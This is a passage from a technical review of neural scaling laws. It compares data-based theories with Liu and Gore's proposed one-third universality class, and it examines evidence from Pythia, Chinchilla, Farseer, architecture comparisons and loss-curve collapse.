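Realistic inputs fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. Most grids of random pixels, for example, look nothing like a photograph. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) assumes that realistic inputs lie on a manifold, a curved surface whose dimension d is much smaller than that of the input space.

If D training examples are spread over this surface, the typical distance from a new input to the nearest example shrinks as D^(−1/d). If the network fits every training example exactly, and both the network and the true function are smooth, the loss is zero at each example and grows as some power n of the distance from it. The loss therefore falls as D^(−n/d). For a network that approximates the function well with flat pieces, n is generally at least 4, because the error grows as the distance squared and the loss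 as the error squared. With n = 4, the exponent n/d is 1/3 for a 12-dimensional surface and 0.1 for a 40-dimensional one.

A similar argument applies to parameters, because the network divides the manifold into about as many pieces as it has parameters. The exponents for data and model size should therefore be equal. In very wide networks, the manifold's dimension d affects the exponents through the kernel's eigenvalues, which decay more slowly when d is larger.

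The evidence for the formula is mixed. When Bahri and colleagues trained networks to imitate other networks, they could choose d, and the exponents followed 4/d. On standard image datasets, where they had to estimate d, the relationship was less clear. Their experiments do support a role for the data in general, since switching image datasets or adding noise to the images strongly changed the exponent. Merging the labels into broader categories did not change it.

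The same work describes exponents that do not depend on the data. If the dataset stays fixed while the network gets wider, the loss approaches a limit, and the remaining difference shrinks as 1/width. The exponent is 1 for any architecture or dataset because the loss is smooth around the limit and the first term of its expansion dominates. By a similar argument, if the network stays fixed while the dataset size D grows, the difference shrinks as 1/D. Language models have data exponents closer to 0.3, so they are not in this regime, but the regime is a clear example of a universal exponent that can be explained without the renormalization group.

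*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) starts from separate skills instead of a smooth surface. Suppose that text requires the k-th most common skill with frequency proportional to 1/k^q, with q > 1, and that networks learn common skills first. If every skill takes the same number of parameters, a network with N parameters learns a number of skills proportional to N. The remaining loss is the total frequency of the unlearned skills, which falls as N^(−(q−1)). If every skill also takes the same number of examples to learn, the number of skills learned from D examples is proportional to D^(1/q), and the loss falls as D^(−(q−1)/q). For q = 1.5, the exponents are 1/2 for parameters and 1/3 for data.

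In this simple version, one exponent determines the other, so measuring both can test it. The usual test case is Chinchilla, a large set of language models that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained at DeepMind in 2022. Besiroglu and colleagues re-analyzed its losses in 2024 and found an exponent of 0.35 for model size, which under the skill account implies 0.26 for data. They found 0.37 for data, whereas the original estimate was 0.28. Whether the skill account looks wrong or roughly right therefore depends on which analysis one trusts.

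Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the Statistics of Natural Language*, predict the data exponent from the statistics of text. Liu and Gore report that prediction as 0.14 to 0.19. A numerical prediction like this tests a theory better than a formula with an unknown d or q does. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe this work as progress but conclude that no framework can yet predict the exponents reliably across realistic settings.

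### One class for all current language models

Liu and Gore propose that the loss of a large, well-trained language model is

L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀.

Here m is the model's width (how many numbers it uses to represent each word or piece of a word), ℓ is the number of layers, and L₀ is the irreducible loss. The training time τ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. Data and architecture affect the coefficients c_τ, c_m and c_ℓ but not the exponents 1/3, 1 and 1.

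Liu and Gore present the hypothesis in a position paper and say that it needs more verification. The hypothesis rests on three earlier papers they wrote with various colleagues, one for each term. They define a universality class by its exponents alone, and their explanations rely on a series expansion, a fact of geometry and an average over layers, without repeated coarse-graining or a fixed point. This is looser than the physicists' definition, but the mechanisms do indicate in advance which changes should alter an exponent.

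### Training time and the Softmax function

A language model's last step is to give each token (a word or piece of a word) a score called a logit. The Softmax function turns the logits y_i into probabilities by dividing each e^(y_i) by their sum. To make one token nearly certain, the model must raise its logit well above the others. In *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that raising it becomes slow in a way that hardly depends on the data.

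Their model has a teacher and a student, each with a single layer of weights followed by softmax. The student starts with all weights at zero and learns to match the teacher's probabilities on random inputs. In their experiments, the student's weights soon pointed in the same direction as the teacher's and then mainly grew in magnitude. The standard deviation s of its logits is therefore enough to track its progress toward the teacher's value, s*.

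Suppose that s* is very large, so the teacher is almost certain about nearly every input. The student is almost certain too, except where its top two logits are within about 1 of each other. Since the gaps between logits grow in proportion to s, the share of inputs with such a near-tie falls as 1/s. Almost all the loss comes from these inputs, so

L ≈ c/s, with slope dL/ds ≈ −c/s².

Gradient descent increases s at a rate proportional to the steepness of the loss, so ds/dτ ∝ 1/s². This means s³ grows in proportion to τ, so s grows as τ^(1/3) and the loss falls as τ^(−1/3). Halving this part of the loss takes eight times as much training. Liu and colleagues obtain the same law from a low-temperature expansion, a standard technique in statistical mechanics, with 1/s as the temperature.

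The structure of the data affects how common near-ties are, and so the coefficient c. It would change the exponent only if it altered how the number of near-ties shrinks with the gap, for example by removing near-ties altogether. With 128 possible outputs, the law holds only when s is above about 3 but still well below s*. When the teacher's probabilities are nearly flat, the loss is approximately quadratic and falls exponentially.

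In the most informative experiment, Liu and colleagues compared two losses on data with power-law structure. With Softmax, the exponent stayed at 1/3 however steep they made the power law. They then removed Softmax and trained the same layer on the squared error of the logits. When the input variances fell as 1/k^q, the exponent became (q − 1)/q, the same formula as in the skill account. The measured curve for q = 2 was close to the predicted 1/2. The older theories may therefore be correct for squared error but not apply to language models.

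But the derivation does not fully cover real training. In the Pythia models, eight openly released language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the spread of the logits at first grew with an exponent close to 1/3. The spread then stopped growing, while the loss kept falling as before. Liu and colleagues reproduced this in the small model with weight decay, which constantly pulls the weights towards zero. They attribute the later progress to the weights changing direction, but have only a heuristic argument for why this should also give an exponent of 1/3.

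### Width and superposition

A language model has to represent tens of thousands of tokens, and many more concepts, with a width of at most a few thousand. In superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, study how this affects the loss in a small network that compresses n features into m numbers and then reconstructs them approximately. In their data, the i-th most common feature appears with frequency proportional to 1/i^q.

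Without superposition, the network gives the m most common features a direction each and ignores the rest. The loss is the total frequency of the ignored features and falls as m^(−(q−1)), which is the skill account again. With strong superposition, every feature has a direction, but reading one feature picks up some interference from others. The loss depends on the squared overlaps between directions. For n unit vectors in m dimensions, the largest squared overlap is at least

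(n − m)/(m(n − 1)),

which is close to 1/m when n is much larger than m. For 1,000 features, this minimum is 0.099 in 10 dimensions and 0.009 in 100. The trained networks came close to the minimum for their most common features, and their loss fell roughly as 1/m.

This exponent depends partly on the data. In the experiments, it was approximately the larger of 1 and 2(q − 1), so it exceeds 1 only when q is above 1.5. Token frequencies in language have q close to 1, well within the range where the data do not affect the exponent. The training method also matters, because Liu and colleagues switched between weak and strong superposition by changing only the weight decay. In a physicist's terms, changing the weight decay moved the small network from one universality class to another.

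They then examined four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, treating each token as a feature. The squared overlaps between token directions fell roughly as 1/m. The fitted exponent for the loss was 0.91 ± 0.04, which is close to 1 but more than two standard errors below it. Wider models in these families also tend to have more layers, so the fit does not show that width accounts for the whole improvement.

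### Depth and averaging

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) considers three ways a network might use extra layers. Later layers might build more abstract features from earlier ones. The layers might instead be small steps along one smooth path, so that more layers give a finer approximation to it. Or they might all make roughly the same correction with different errors, which partly cancel. In the last case, the average of ℓ independent errors has a variance proportional to 1/ℓ, and the loss also falls as 1/ℓ because it is approximately quadratic in the error.

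To find out which case applies, they followed the internal activations of Pythia models from layer to layer. In the 410-million-parameter model, the first and last layers changed the activations a great deal, while the middle layers each rotated them by a similar small angle. This held for 99.6% of tokens, and most of the exceptions they checked were the first tokens of documents. This is evidence against the middle layers building a hierarchy, because simple inputs would then have stopped changing early. In deeper models, each middle layer made a smaller change, roughly in proportion to 1/ℓ. Successive changes were only weakly correlated, which counts against a smooth path.

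A depth exponent of 1 in a language model could mean averaging, or a smooth path and too little training. In small networks that imitated a smooth path, the exponent was near 1 early in training and rose to 3 only after long training. The case for averaging therefore depends on what Liu and colleagues saw inside the models.

It also leaves open why the layers should be so similar. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) examines a possible explanation in attention, the part of a transformer that brings in information from other tokens. Earlier theory of a simplified, linear form of attention had tied the depth exponent to a power law in the data. If the nonlinearity causes the 1/ℓ law, attention resembles Softmax in the output layer, where the data also determine the exponent in the linear version of the problem.

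### The one-third and one-sixth laws

Scaling laws usually refer to the number of parameters N, which is about 12m²ℓ for a large transformer. Liu and Gore ask which shape gives the lowest loss for a given N. Making the model 1% wider means giving up about 2% of its layers. The width term then falls by 1% of its value and the depth term rises by 2% of its value. At the best shape these changes cancel, so

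c_m/m = 2c_ℓ/ℓ, or m/ℓ = c_m/(2c_ℓ).

The best ratio of width to depth is therefore the same at every size. Both m and ℓ grow as N^(1/3), and the sum of the two terms falls as N^(−1/3).

Most language models are trained on each piece of text about once, so the amount of data D is roughly proportional to τ and the time term becomes c_D/D^(1/3). Training takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations. For a fixed C, 1% more parameters means 1% less data, so the size and data terms are equal at the optimum. N and D then both grow as C^(1/2). The reducible loss L − L₀ falls as C^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as much compute.

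With exponents this small, a small change in a coefficient has a large effect on the compute needed. An architecture that lowered the compute law's coefficient by 10% would reach the same loss with 47% less compute, since 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53. The best number of tokens per parameter is (c_D/c_N)³, where c_N is the coefficient of the N^(−1/3) law. This is 36 for Chinchilla and 21 for Farseer, a separate family of language models. The shape of the model matters much less. The Chinchilla coefficients give a best width-to-depth ratio of 64, but any ratio between 20 and 180 raises the reducible loss by less than 5%.

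### How well the formula fits

Liu and Gore fitted their formula to Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer with the exponents held at the theoretical values. They also ran fits with the exponents free to vary, which are the more useful test.

| Models | Data used | Exponent for | Predicted | Free fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 4 of 8 models, fitted separately | Training time | 0.333 | 0.31 to 0.37 |
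| Chinchilla | 235 of 245 points | Data | 0.333 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Chinchilla | 235 of 245 points | Width | 1 | 0.87 ± 0.06 |
| Chinchilla | 235 of 245 points | Depth | 1 | 0.97 ± 0.20 |
| Farseer | 324 of 404 points | Model size | 0.333 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer | 324 of 404 points | Data | 0.333 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |

The time law has the best support. After Liu and Gore subtracted a separately fitted final loss from each Pythia model's curve, the curves for different sizes overlapped. Width and depth are harder to test with Pythia because the sizes cover a narrow range. Liu and Gore left out the two smallest models and fitted three unknown constants to the remaining six, and they acknowledge that this evidence is less conclusive. In Farseer, width is exactly proportional to depth, so its data cannot separate the two terms.

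Liu and Gore dropped the 10 Chinchilla runs with the least data and the 80 Farseer runs with the highest loss, a fifth of the total, arguing that these models had trained too little for the law to apply. That is reasonable for a law that holds only at large scale, but they chose how many runs to drop by minimizing the uncertainty of the fit with fixed exponents. This favors points that already agree with those exponents, and the fits with free exponents used the same points.

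The fitted exponents depend on which Chinchilla points are used, and can change by more than their stated errors. In their work on depth, Liu and colleagues fitted about 200 of the points and found exponents of 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data. The two fits' data exponents differ by 0.04, although each has a stated error of 0.01.

The compute law appears to fit much better. Liu and Gore's curve accounts for more than 99% of the variation in the best loss for both Chinchilla and Farseer. But they located each best loss with a formula that already contained the one-third exponents, so the close fit is mainly a consistency check.

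### What a different dataset should do

The two views make different predictions about training the same architecture on several datasets with different statistics. The data-based theories predict different exponents. Liu and Gore predict different coefficients but the same exponents, as long as the correct outputs are peaked and the feature frequencies are not too skewed.

Existing results do not settle the question. Bahri and colleagues observed these changes in image classifiers, and their theory assumes networks that have fitted a fixed dataset exactly, whereas language models normally make a single pass over new data. The Softmax experiments varied the data directly, but only in very small networks. Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer differed in training data, but also in training settings and model shapes, so similar exponents across them are suggestive at best.

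In *On the Origin of Neural Scaling Laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) obtained power laws in the loss from data that contained none, so a power law in the loss does not always require one in the data. A power law in the data could still affect the exponent, however. Liu and colleagues cite the result in support of their view but note that it does not explain why the exponent for training time is so small. Simon and colleagues cite it as a reason to think that exponents may depend on the architecture and the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights), which would be hard to reconcile with a single universality class.

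Agreement with 1/3 is not enough to decide between the views, because the manifold account predicts equal exponents for data and model size, and both are 1/3 if the manifold's dimension d is 12. Liu and Gore's hypothesis has the advantage of fixing the value in advance, whereas the manifold account could fit almost any value by changing d.

Changing the output layer would be another useful test. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model could use a hierarchy of tokens instead of choosing from the whole vocabulary. Its outputs might then no longer be peaked in the relevant sense, and the exponent for training time should change. If it stayed at 1/3, softmax would probably not be the cause.

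### Early and late training

Liu and Gore suggest that both views could be right about different stages of training. Early on, a model's predictions are spread over many tokens and the loss is only weakly nonlinear. This is close to the squared-error case, where the exponent depends on the data. Later, the predictions become peaked and the one-third law applies. They note that the range of 0.14 to 0.19 that Cagnetta and colleagues predict agrees with early training, while later training follows a steeper law.

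Halving the data term takes 38 to 141 times as much data if the exponent is between 0.14 and 0.19, but only 8 times as much if it is 1/3. On a logarithmic plot, the curve should become steeper as training goes on, and a single power law fitted across both stages would have an exponent in between. That may be why the original Chinchilla analysis found 0.28, although Liu and colleagues point instead to how its learning rates varied between runs.

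The proposal is plausible because the same small network shows both kinds of behavior, but in language models the evidence for the change so far is a bend in the loss curve. A stronger test would use the spread of the logits to predict when the bend occurs, and check whether the exponent depends on the dataset before the bend but not after it. The fits to Chinchilla and Farseer cannot provide this test because they leave out many of the least-trained runs.

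### Whether the exponents are simple fractions

Simon and colleagues write that the observed exponents "do not appear to be simple fractions" of the kind an elementary argument about dimensions would give. They report a widespread belief that structure in the data largely determines the exponents. If they are right, the one-third law is at best an approximation.

Part of the disagreement is about how to measure an exponent. In an influential early study of scaling laws, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found a data exponent of 0.095. According to Liu and colleagues, that fit implicitly set the irreducible loss to zero, which may have made the exponent far too small. The Chinchilla estimates of 0.28 and 0.37 come from the same set of models and lie on either side of 1/3. Neither is a simple fraction, but they differ by 0.09, so at least one is off by 0.045 or more.

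The Farseer result is harder for Liu and Gore to explain. Its exponent for model size is more than three standard errors below 1/3, and they describe it only as "broadly consistent". They could reply that their law is asymptotic and finite models have not reached it yet, much like the ionic fluids measured too far from their critical points. This would be convincing only if the fitted exponents move towards 1/3 as models grow.

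The measurement on the iron film was no more precise than these fits but was still convincing, because the main alternatives were far from the predicted value. The data-based theories of neural networks allow any value, including 0.30 and 0.35, so a measurement has to be much more precise to favor 1/3 over them.

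## Measured scaling across architectures

Whether scaling exponents come from the data or from Softmax, most architectural details should change only the coefficients. Many machine-learning researchers believe this on practical grounds. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) call it the conventional wisdom and present measurements against it in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*.

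### Evidence that architecture changes only the coefficients

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites Hestness and colleagues (2017) and a machine translation study by Bansal and colleagues (2022) as finding that scaling exponents change little across architectures or optimizers.

Gundlach and colleagues obtained a similar result with newer designs. They took a modern transformer and replaced four components with older versions: the activation function, the normalization (which keeps activations at a steady size), the method of marking word positions, and the learning-rate schedule. The modern and "retro" transformers had nearly identical exponents. Most of the individual improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

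Optimizers seemed to behave the same way. The gap between Adam, a standard optimizer for language models, and plain stochastic gradient descent stayed about the same across scales. Chen and colleagues cite two other studies in which Muon, a newer optimizer, was 40% more compute-efficient across scales than AdamW, a variant of Adam.

In the theoretical paper *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that scaling exponents may depend on the dataset but be the same for many deep architectures, which would differ, perhaps substantially, in their coefficients. This class might include convolutional networks and state-space models, which process text without attention. Shallow networks and kernel methods would fall outside it because they cannot learn even simple artificial grammars.

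### Compute multipliers

To compare two architectures, researchers often ask how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. Suppose a standard model and a variant follow

L = E + A/C^γ and L = E + A′/C^γ′,

where C is compute and the irreducible loss E is the same for both. The compute multiplier is the standard model's compute divided by the variant's at equal loss. If γ = γ′, the multiplier is (A/A′)^(1/γ) at every scale. If γ′ is larger, the multiplier grows in proportion to C^(1 − γ/γ′), where C is the standard model's compute.

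When the multiplier is plotted against compute, a better coefficient therefore gives a flat line and a better exponent gives a rising one. But a rising line can have other causes. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of how compute is divided between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues recommended adding less data as compute grows than the later Chinchilla study did. If the Chinchilla analysis is right, the two approaches are similarly efficient in the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested, but their efficiency differs more at larger scales. The multiplier then grows even though the architecture is the same.

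### Transformers and LSTMs

The clearest difference in exponents is between transformers and LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older architecture for language. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and stores what it has read in a fixed-size memory, while a transformer's attention can directly use every earlier token in its context. According to Chen and colleagues, Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that transformers have a better exponent for model size because they exploit long contexts.

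Gundlach and colleagues tested this again with LSTMs of up to 20.5 million parameters and transformers of up to 29 million. They tuned the learning rate for each family and assumed an irreducible loss of 1.9. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to get within 3.4 of that loss, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5 of it.

This implies that the exponents differ greatly. The multiplier grew 3.7-fold while the reducible loss fell by a factor of only 1.36, so 1/γ for the LSTMs must exceed 1/γ for the transformers by about 4.2. If the transformers' exponent were 1/6, for example, the LSTMs' would be about 0.10.

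The models were tiny by current standards, and the floor of 1.9 is an assumption. However, the comparison at equal loss hardly depends on the floor, and Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech data that also found steeper scaling for transformers. Their estimates of a 77-fold advantage at 2017 compute levels and a 352-fold advantage at 2023 levels are less secure, because both assume that the fitted lines continue far beyond the largest models they trained.

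The result fits the analogy with physics quite well. A magnet's universality class depends partly on the range of its forces, and transformers and LSTMs differ in how far apart two words can be and still interact directly. But nobody predicted the LSTM's exponent from this property the way physicists predicted β for the iron film.

### Ten architectures under one recipe

For *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained over 100 models of ten architectures, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. They fitted a straight line to each architecture's performance against compute, and the standard transformer had the steepest slope.

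| Architecture | Difference from the standard transformer | Slope | Loss, "base" size | Loss, "large" size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | None | 0.54 | 1.75 | 1.61 |
| Universal Transformer | Reuses the same layer weights repeatedly | 0.50 | 1.91 | 1.67 |
| Mixture of Softmaxes | Combines several Softmax functions at the output | 0.43 | 1.70 | 1.56 |
| Performer | Replaces attention with a cheaper approximation | 0.25 | 2.23 | 2.16 |
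| ALBERT | Shares weights across all layers | 0.08 | 2.28 | 2.20 |

These slopes are not the scaling law's exponents, because the fits have no term for irreducible loss. Without that term, a model with a better coefficient can have a flatter slope because it is already closer to its irreducible loss. This may be true of the Mixture of Softmaxes model, which had a lower loss than the standard transformer at every named size but also a flatter slope. The two models could have equal exponents and still show this pattern.

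The Performer differs in being both worse and slower to improve. From base to large, the compute for one pass through the model roughly tripled for both architectures. The transformer's loss fell by 0.14 and the Performer's by 0.07. If the two architectures had the same exponent and floor, the Performer's loss should have fallen more, since it started further above the floor. Unless the Performer was badly trained, it must have had a lower exponent or a higher floor.

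Poor training is a serious possibility. Tay and colleagues trained every model for 524,288 steps with the same optimizer and type of learning-rate schedule, so they did not tune each architecture separately or train each size for the compute-optimal time. The Switch Transformer activates only some of its parameters for each token. Tay and colleagues say they scaled its largest version badly, which makes the family's slope of 0.23 hard to interpret.

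Perhaps the most useful finding is that architectures close to the standard transformer had similar scaling slopes, while larger changes to how tokens exchange information tended to lower the slope. This would be consistent with a universality class that includes most transformer variants but not every language model.

### Changing the exponent through depth

Chen and colleagues addressed the tuning problem by fitting a separate training recipe for each architecture. They trained eight series of models, which they call ladders, at budgets from about 10^18 to 10^20 arithmetic operations. The standard transformers had 120 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

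They divided each network into three groups of layers and changed the middle group, the core, in three ways:

- A boundary operator normalizes the activations before each pass through the core and before the last group, then adds back the output of the first group.
- Looping runs the core more than once with the same weights.
- Model growth starts training with two passes through the core and switches to four partway through. The extra passes can share the original weights or use copies that then train separately.

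The boundary operator addresses a weakness of deep transformers that researchers call the curse of depth. Each layer adds its result to a running total, which grows with depth, so later layers change the total by a smaller and smaller fraction. Some of them have very little effect.

| Model | Multiplier at 10^18 operations | Multiplier at 10^20 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper standard transformer | 1.08 | 1.08 |
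| Boundary operator, one pass | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Boundary operator, two passes, shared weights | 1.10 | 1.26 |
| Boundary operator, two passes, separate weights | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Growth with shared weights | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Growth with separate weights | 1.30 | 1.55 |

Ratios given by Chen and colleagues yield both values for the two-pass model with shared weights and the lower value for growth with shared weights. Extra depth alone produces a constant gain. Every model with the boundary operator has a rising multiplier, and growth makes it rise further. Growth also helped a transformer without the operator, so the effect of growth does not depend on the operator.

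Chen and colleagues think both changes work by increasing the depth a model can use. To estimate this depth, they turned the running total after each layer into a prediction and found the first layer whose prediction was close to the model's final one. At 10^20 operations, this was layer 20 in the deeper standard transformer, layer 24 in an equally deep model with the boundary operator, and layer 36 in the grown model. They acknowledge that this is only a proxy, since later layers may still change the prediction.

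Another experiment supports the explanation more directly. When depth was fixed at 11 layers and only width increased, the advantage of the boundary operator no longer grew with scale. Muon also gave a constant advantage over Adam when only width increased, but its advantage shrank when depth increased too. Whether a change alters the exponent can therefore depend on how the network is scaled. A list of relevant and irrelevant changes for neural networks would have to state which dimensions of the network are growing.

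### Looped transformers and fixed exponents

Liu and Gore list normalization schemes among the choices that should affect the coefficients. These results are hard to reconcile with that claim, because the boundary operator consists of a normalization and an addition.

Explanations of scaling exponents based on Softmax or on many similar layers give no reason to expect new exponents from looping, since a looped transformer keeps both features. Chen and colleagues found that weight sharing alone does not improve the exponent. A two-pass model with shared weights needed 8% more compute than its counterpart with separate weights at 10^18 operations and 6% more at 10^20. They also cite a concurrent study in which the advantage of a looped model with sparsely activated parameters grew with scale, but that study used a proprietary architecture and dataset.

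Liu and Gore could reply that all these models approach the same law, the standard transformer more slowly. Their term for depth assumes that added layers keep contributing. If many layers in a standard transformer contribute little, its loss would fall more slowly than their law predicts, and the boundary operator would correct this. The multiplier would then stop rising once the curse of depth stopped getting worse. Ladders that end at 10^20 operations cannot show whether the multiplier stops rising.

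Growth is harder to explain in this way, because its measured advantage over the same model without growth rose from 1.09 to 1.16. Keeping a model shallow for most of its training saves compute, but the saving should be constant if that share of training is about the same at every size. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models can use a smaller share of their depth early in training, so growth avoids more waste at larger scales.

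All these measurements, in which weight sharing was a handicap, used fresh text. Weight sharing became an advantage when Chen and colleagues repeated 100 million tokens ten times. The best number of loops then rose from about one to about seven as compute increased, and adding loops matched the best loss of larger, carefully tuned models while using 2.2 times less compute. The researchers think overfitting depends on how many weights a model stores, so reusing weights adds depth without increasing overfitting.

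### An extrapolation to eight times the compute

To test their fitted law, Chen and colleagues trained a grown model with separate weights using 1.23 × 10^21 operations, eight times the largest budget in the fit. The model had 7.4 billion parameters by the end of training. Its loss was 0.03 below the predicted value.

They left this run out of every fit, so it is a real test of the grown model's scaling law. It tests the advantage over a standard transformer only indirectly, because they did not train one with the same budget. Their multiplier of 1.8 at this point compares the grown model with an extrapolated curve.

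If the reducible loss at this scale is about 1, a multiplier of 1.8 corresponds to a difference in loss of about 0.07, so the error of 0.03 is nearly half the size of the effect. The grown model's loss was lower than predicted, but a standard transformer's might have been too.

The grown model also matched an estimated score for GPT-3 13B, an OpenAI model from 2020, on 22 language tasks, with roughly 20 times less compute. Most of that reduction must come from other differences, such as the training data. Chen and colleagues describe the comparison as indicative, not controlled.

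### Measuring a five percent difference

Chen and colleagues project that the multiplier will rise from 1.8 at 1.23 × 10^21 operations to 2.7 at 10^25. If the two models have the same irreducible loss, the formula for the multiplier gives

1 − γ/γ′ = log(2.7/1.8) / log(10^25 / (1.23 × 10^21)) ≈ 0.045.

The exponents therefore differ by only about 5%. This agrees with the fitted values, which are 0.1146 for the grown model and 0.1095 for the standard transformer on one dataset, and 0.1168 and 0.1113 on another. Similar gaps on two datasets are some evidence that the difference is real, although both consist of web text.

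A difference this small is hard to establish over a hundredfold range of compute. With an exponent of 0.111, the standard transformer's reducible loss falls by only 40% between 10^18 and 10^20 operations. Over the same range, the ratio between the two models' reducible losses changes by less than 3%, and the claim about exponents depends on that change.

The regression errors are below 0.001, so scatter around the fitted lines does not explain a gap of 0.005. But those errors do not include uncertainty in the irreducible loss, which Chen and colleagues fitted to the standard transformer and then used for all the other architectures. Sharing one value is reasonable in principle because the irreducible loss is supposed to be a property of the text. The fitted value, however, also includes the effects of anything the formula leaves out, and those effects may differ between architectures.

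If the grown model's effective floor were lower than the standard transformer's by only 5% of its reducible loss (0.05 for a reducible loss of 1), using the shared floor would inflate its exponent by about 5%. That is enough to account for the whole difference in exponents. The multiplier would still have risen over the measured range, but the projection to 10^25 would be wrong.

The floor matters even more for the absolute values of the exponents. Liu and Gore predict an exponent of 1/6, or 0.167, for the compute-optimal loss, but the standard transformer's fitted exponent is 0.111. That gap is about ten times the gap between the standard and grown models. Raising the fitted exponent to 1/6 would require raising the floor by about a third of the reducible loss. These models may be too small for the asymptotic law to apply, but the discrepancy is larger than any that Liu and Gore found in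 Chinchilla or Farseer.

Hyperparameters can hide or exaggerate a difference in exponents. Chen and colleagues trained the one-pass model with the boundary operator using settings that suited the standard transformer. This raised its loss by only 0.008 at 210 million parameters, but the advantage that had grown with model size became constant. Keeping each architecture's settings fixed at all sizes exaggerated the difference instead. The standard transformer needs the largest reductions in learning rate as it grows, so a fixed rate hurt it most and made the looped and grown models look better than they were.

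The same objection applies to older comparisons that used one recipe for every architecture, whether or not they found different exponents. The gap between LSTMs and transformers is harder to explain this way because it is much larger.

### Loss-curve collapse

A training run's whole loss curve contains much more information than its final loss. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found that loss curves from models of different sizes can fall almost exactly onto one another after a simple rescaling.

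Let T be the compute-optimal length of training for a particular model and x the fraction of training completed. The normalized loss is

ℓ(x) = (L(xT) − E) / (L(T) − E).

Every curve therefore ends at x = 1, ℓ = 1. Qiu and colleagues applied this to transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters that learned to predict chess moves or small generated images one token at a time. They also trained fully connected networks of different widths on an artificial regression problem. In each case, the curves for different sizes collapsed onto one curve.

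For a constant learning rate, ordinary scaling laws explain the collapse. Let n be the number of parameters and t the number of training tokens so far, and choose units so that

L = E + t^(−μ) + n^(−ν).

Compute is proportional to nt. For a fixed amount of compute, the best model size satisfies μt^(−μ) = νn^(−ν), so at the end of training the data term is always r = ν/μ times the size term. Substituting this into the normalized loss gives

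ℓ(x) = (r x^(−μ) + 1) / (r + 1).

The expression no longer contains the model size n. With the exponents Liu and Gore propose, μ = ν = 1/3, the reducible loss one eighth of the way through training would be 1.5 times its final value in a model of any size.

The derivation also shows why the collapse requires an accurate E. An error in E leaves a constant in both the numerator and the denominator, so n no longer cancels. Qiu and colleagues found that the collapse failed when they used offsets far from their fitted E.

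### Differences smaller than the noise

Two runs of the same model with different random seeds have slightly different loss curves. Qiu and colleagues use this variation as a noise floor. For each x, they compare σ, the relative spread of one model's reducible loss across seeds, with Δ, the relative spread of the normalized curves across model sizes and seeds.

With a constant learning rate, Δ is about as large as σ for most of training. When the learning rate falls to zero by the end, Δ is smaller than σ for up to the last half of training. In this effect, called supercollapse, the curves of different models agree more closely than the raw curves of identical models trained with different seeds.

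This happens because each run's curve is divided by its own final loss. A run that is 1% worse than average late in training will probably finish about 1% worse too, and the division cancels this shared deviation. The remaining differences come from noise between that point and the end of training. Little noise accumulates when the learning rate is small, so the curves converge. Qiu and colleagues predict that Δ is proportional to the square root of the current learning rate times the fraction of training left, measured in accumulated learning rate, and their data follow this closely.

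The changing learning rate creates another puzzle. It bends the loss curves so much that the sum of two power laws no longer fits them, yet they still collapse. To explain this, Qiu and colleagues use a simple model of the noise in stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, and the error in that estimate pushes the weights around. For a quadratic loss whose noise changes slowly, the extra loss late in training is approximately

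¼ η Tr(Σ),

where η is the learning rate and Tr(Σ) is the total variance of the gradient noise. Lowering η removes some of this extra loss.

Adding α(η′ − η)Tr(Σ′) to the loss curve for a constant learning rate predicts the curve for another schedule, where primes mark the new schedule's values. On the image task, a single fitted value, α = 0.21, worked well for all the schedules, model sizes and training lengths shown. The measured noise variance was roughly proportional to the reducible loss, with a ratio that depended on x and the schedule but hardly on model size. A new schedule therefore multiplies the reducible loss by the same factor in small and large models, which preserves the collapse.

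The noise model is incomplete. For next-token prediction, Qiu and colleagues would expect the noise to follow the total loss, and they do not know why it follows the reducible loss instead. Including a further term in their calculation sometimes made the predictions worse. They also take the power laws as given, and suggest that starting from the collapse might lead to a deeper explanation, much as the renormalization group did in physics.

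### When the curves stop collapsing

The collapse fails when hyperparameters are scaled badly. Qiu and colleagues normally adjusted the learning rate with width in the fully connected networks. When they used the same rate at every width, the normalized curves separated, even among small models whose final losses were almost the same. In the chess models, the best amount of training data grew as model size to the power 1.02. Using an exponent of 1.2 instead made the final losses only slightly worse but clearly separated the curves.

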